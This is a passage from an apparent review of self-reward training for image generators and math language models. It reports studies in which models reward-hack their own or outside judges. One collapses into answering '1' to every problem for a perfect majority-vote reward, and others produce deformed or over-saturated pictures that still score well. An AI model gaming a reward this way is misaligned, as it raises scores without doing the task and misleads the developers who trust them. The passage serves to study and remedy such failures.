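| Own judge, locked, no outside checks | 44.9 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| Outside panel, every picture | 51.5 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, every picture | 56.0 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 85.9 |
| Full repair, 1/32 of pictures checked | 57.5 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 86.1 |
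| Full repair, 1/16 of pictures checked | 60.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 | 86.5 |

At 1/16 coverage, the repair beat Qwen on both benchmarks with both models, and all four differences were statistically significant. At 1/32, it still led in all four comparisons, but only the DPG-Bench difference on Scale-RAE was significant. On Scale-RAE, a step took 2.9 seconds with the repair at 1/16 coverage and 10.4 seconds with Qwen. Raters who compared pictures from these two versions chose the repaired model's as the better match in 61.1% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

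Most of the recovery came from the outside checks. With the locked judge, Scale-RAE scored 44.9 on GenEval. Adding outside checks on 1/16 of the pictures at regular intervals raised the score to 54.4, scoring the latents under noise raised it to 58.5, and choosing which pictures to check raised it to 60.2. Chen and Pan don't report a version that scores under noise without outside checks. With checks on only 1/64 of the pictures at regular intervals, the model scored 50.1 on GenEval, barely above its score before training, and its DPG-Bench score was lower than before training. The model's own scores were evidently useful once outside checks kept correcting them.

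Locking the judge clearly matters, but the evidence for letting it change during the first 250 steps is weaker. The panel's score fell by 0.54 when the judge was locked at step 250 and by 0.58 when it was frozen from the start. The ranges across runs overlapped, so the delay may make no difference.

The results on Show-o2 show that the failure and the repair are not limited to one model. But Chen and Pan compared frozen and shared judges only on Scale-RAE, so the evidence that sharing damages the judge comes from a single model.

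### Outside judges can fail too

Separately from self-verification, the table shows that the model scored lower on GenEval when the panel scored every picture during training than when it scored one in sixteen. Yet the panel's own score rose more, by 1.39 compared with 0.34. The model may have learned to exploit flaws in the panel's scoring. But the panel also rewards attractive pictures, which GenEval doesn't measure, so some of the rise could mean that the pictures really did become more attractive.

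Reward hacking is when a model raises an imperfect score without doing better at what the score is meant to measure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* by training a small version of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with various outside judges. Each judge changed the pictures in a different way. HPS, a model of human preference, led to over-saturated colours, and the scores in that run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. An object detector led to plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Training with both judges together helped only partly.

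Every judge also let through deformed objects, such as duplicated limbs or a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one deformed. HPS gave the clean picture a higher score in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Training on these scores therefore can't reliably discourage deformities.

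The remedy was to add a second judge that looks only for deformities, a vision-language model whose instruction was tuned on about 200 labelled pictures. It preferred the clean picture in 80% of pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the realism score on WISE, the test of world knowledge, from 0.45 to 0.58. The untrained model had scored 0.36, so training on HPS alone also improved realism by this measure. Reward hacking can therefore make some qualities of a picture worse while others improve.

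*Learning to Generate via Understanding* cites reward hacking as a reason to prefer a model's own understanding over outside scores. Scale-RAE's results weaken that argument, since a model can exploit its own judge too. An outside judge at least can't be damaged through shared weights.

### Majority votes in mathematics

Language models fail in a similar way when they train on their own answers to mathematical problems. A simple self-reward is the majority vote. The model answers a problem many times, and

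reward = 1 if an answer is the most common one, 0 otherwise

Training a model on its own most common answer often works at first, because that answer is right more often than a typical single answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem 40% of the time, more often than any other answer. Training pushes that towards 100%. If it gives the right answer to another problem 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, training pushes the wrong answer towards 100% and the right one towards zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a single problem pushes the model's initial most common answer towards 100%, whether or not it is right.

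When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was rewarded only for matching the majority vote among 32 answers, it improved about as much on a standard set of 12,000 competition problems as it did when rewarded for matching the correct answers. The votes also became more accurate for a while, so the judge initially improved with the generator. On a harder set called DAPO, the model improved at first and then suddenly collapsed. After 1,200 steps, it gave the answer 1 to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text. This earned a perfect reward because all 32 answers agreed.

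Several changes prevented or delayed the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems avoided it for at least three passes through the data. A small set of problems with known answers showed when to stop training. Training was also stable when the original model voted once and its answers were kept as fixed labels. The results were about as good as the best from votes that were updated during training.

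Fixing the labels worked better here than freezing the judge did for images, which may be because a fixed label accepts only one answer. If the stored answer is 12, it may be wrong, but the model can't find another wrong answer that the label accepts. A frozen image judge has to score images that didn't exist when the developer froze it, so the generator can find new images that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

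The collapse happens in more than one model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the majority vote and a reward based on the model's confidence in each next word. Under prolonged training, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised in mathematics, avoided problems, and only with the vote. When it was trained on its confidence, it collapsed after about 200 steps.

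A collapse can also be limited to one kind of task. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models whose mathematics had collapsed after training with majority voting did about as well as before on programming and general questions. The paper suggests that they had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final box while their reasoning stayed mostly intact. Models trained on their own confidence got worse at those other tasks too.

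Confident errors do the most harm. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how a model that is confidently wrong gives its own mistake too much reward and then learns it more firmly. Training therefore worsens the shared-error problem by making the error appear in more of the model's outputs.

### Why other self-reward studies succeeded

These failures seem to conflict with the gains from self-reward described earlier. The study by Huang and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with these failures, because BAGEL improved after training on scores from its own understanding half.

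A newer success is *Prism* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which models write illustrated stories and tutorials, and a frozen copy of the model judges the text and the pictures separately. If only the text passes, a frozen copy redraws the pictures to fit it. If only the pictures pass, it rewrites the text. The model then trains on the corrected version if it passes another check. When the researchers let these copies change along with the generator, training collapsed.

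With frozen copies as judges, GenEval scores rose from 76.5% to 78.3% for BAGEL and from 85.8% to 89.2% for another unified model, SenseNova-U1. The judge's verdicts account for about half of the second gain, since SenseNova-U1 still reached 87.6% when Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the verdicts' consequences. However, BAGEL's OneIG score for rendering text fell from 0.366 to 0.339.

The table lists these studies alongside the failures. The GenEval changes come from different models and starting points, so their direction is more informative than their size.

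| Study | Reward | Input to the judge | Judge during training | Amount of training | GenEval change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Pan, frozen | Strength of "yes" | Latent | Fixed | 2,000 steps, 24,000 pictures | −7.6 |
| Chen and Pan, shared | Strength of "yes" | Latent | Changes | 2,000 steps, 24,000 pictures | −9.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, BAGEL | Likelihood of the prompt | Picture, through two encoders | Probably fixed | 380 steps, 195,000 pictures | +5.5 |
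| Zhang and colleagues, BAGEL | Verdicts on text and pictures | Finished pictures | Fixed | About 40 steps | +1.8 |
| SRUM, BAGEL | Scores for regions and whole picture | Finished pictures | Scores stored before training | Pictures from the original model | +0.6 |
| Han and colleagues, Janus-Pro | Yes-or-no filter | Finished pictures | Changes, but gives most verdicts before training | About 3,400 examples | Up to +1.5 |

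The description of BAGEL's judge as "probably fixed" is an inference. Huang and colleagues optimise the half of the model that generates, and BAGEL keeps separate weights for the images it generates, so training need not change the weights that do the judging. The figure of 40 steps for *Prism* is based on the assumption that each of its 2,400 prompts supplied one example.

The choice of outside scorer can't explain the disagreement, since GenEval appears on both sides.

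Freezing the judge isn't enough to explain the successes either, because Scale-RAE lost 7.6 points with a frozen judge. The timing of the verdicts may matter more. SRUM and Han and colleagues mostly collected theirs before training began, so the judge scored familiar kinds of picture and the generator had little chance to find images the judge would score wrongly. *Prism* scores new outputs throughout training, but over so few steps that the model may not have changed much.

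The form of the reward is the best-supported explanation, because Huang and colleagues varied it while keeping the model and the training the same. BAGEL's GenEval score rose when the reward was the likelihood of the prompt, but fell when it was the probability of "yes" or a rating. Chen and Pan's semantic judge used the strength of "yes", so it belongs with the forms that lowered BAGEL's score. One plausible but untested reason for the difference is that a likelihood score is harder to exploit because it depends on every word of the prompt, while a "yes" reduces the whole comparison to one word.

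A yes-or-no question can still work, however. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged whether Scale-RAE's pictures matched their prompts, training raised the GenEval score by 6.5 points. Qwen is larger than Scale-RAE's own judge, shares no weights with the generator, and judges finished pictures, and any of these differences could explain the gain. Scale-RAE's language model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and Show-o2 is about that size in total. BAGEL is much larger, and its understanding half may make fewer errors for the generator to exploit.

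Differences in training prompts can't fully explain why the papers' results differ. SRUM and *Learning to Generate via Understanding* trained on prompts similar to those in the benchmarks, which would favour them, while Chen and Pan used ordinary photo captions and removed any that closely matched a benchmark prompt. But training on those captions still led to a large gain when Qwen was the judge.

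Judging latents may also be riskier than judging pictures. A latent could contain a feature that makes the judge output "yes" but hardly shows in the decoded picture. Nobody has compared the same judge on both, so this remains a guess.

The length of training is hard to compare across the two studies. Chen and Pan ran about five times as many steps as Huang and colleagues but generated only an eighth as many pictures, and one method may change the generator more in a single step than another does in ten. The frozen judge's agreement with the panel had also started to fall by step 250, when Chen and Pan first measured it, so stopping at 380 steps would not have avoided the problem entirely. However, agreement may fall before the GenEval score does, and BAGEL's gains might shrink or reverse with longer training.

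Huang and colleagues say that their reward makes the generator more consistent with the model's own understanding. That helps as long as the understanding is more accurate than the generation. Once the generator has learned all it can from the judge, further training can only make it match the judge's mistakes more closely. To find that point, researchers could train BAGEL for several thousand steps on the likelihood score and, separately, on the probability of "yes", testing each reward with both a frozen and a shared judge. They would need outside scores for the pictures throughout training and human labels for a fresh sample at each checkpoint, because a test set made before training can't show whether a frozen judge has become less accurate on the generator's newer pictures.
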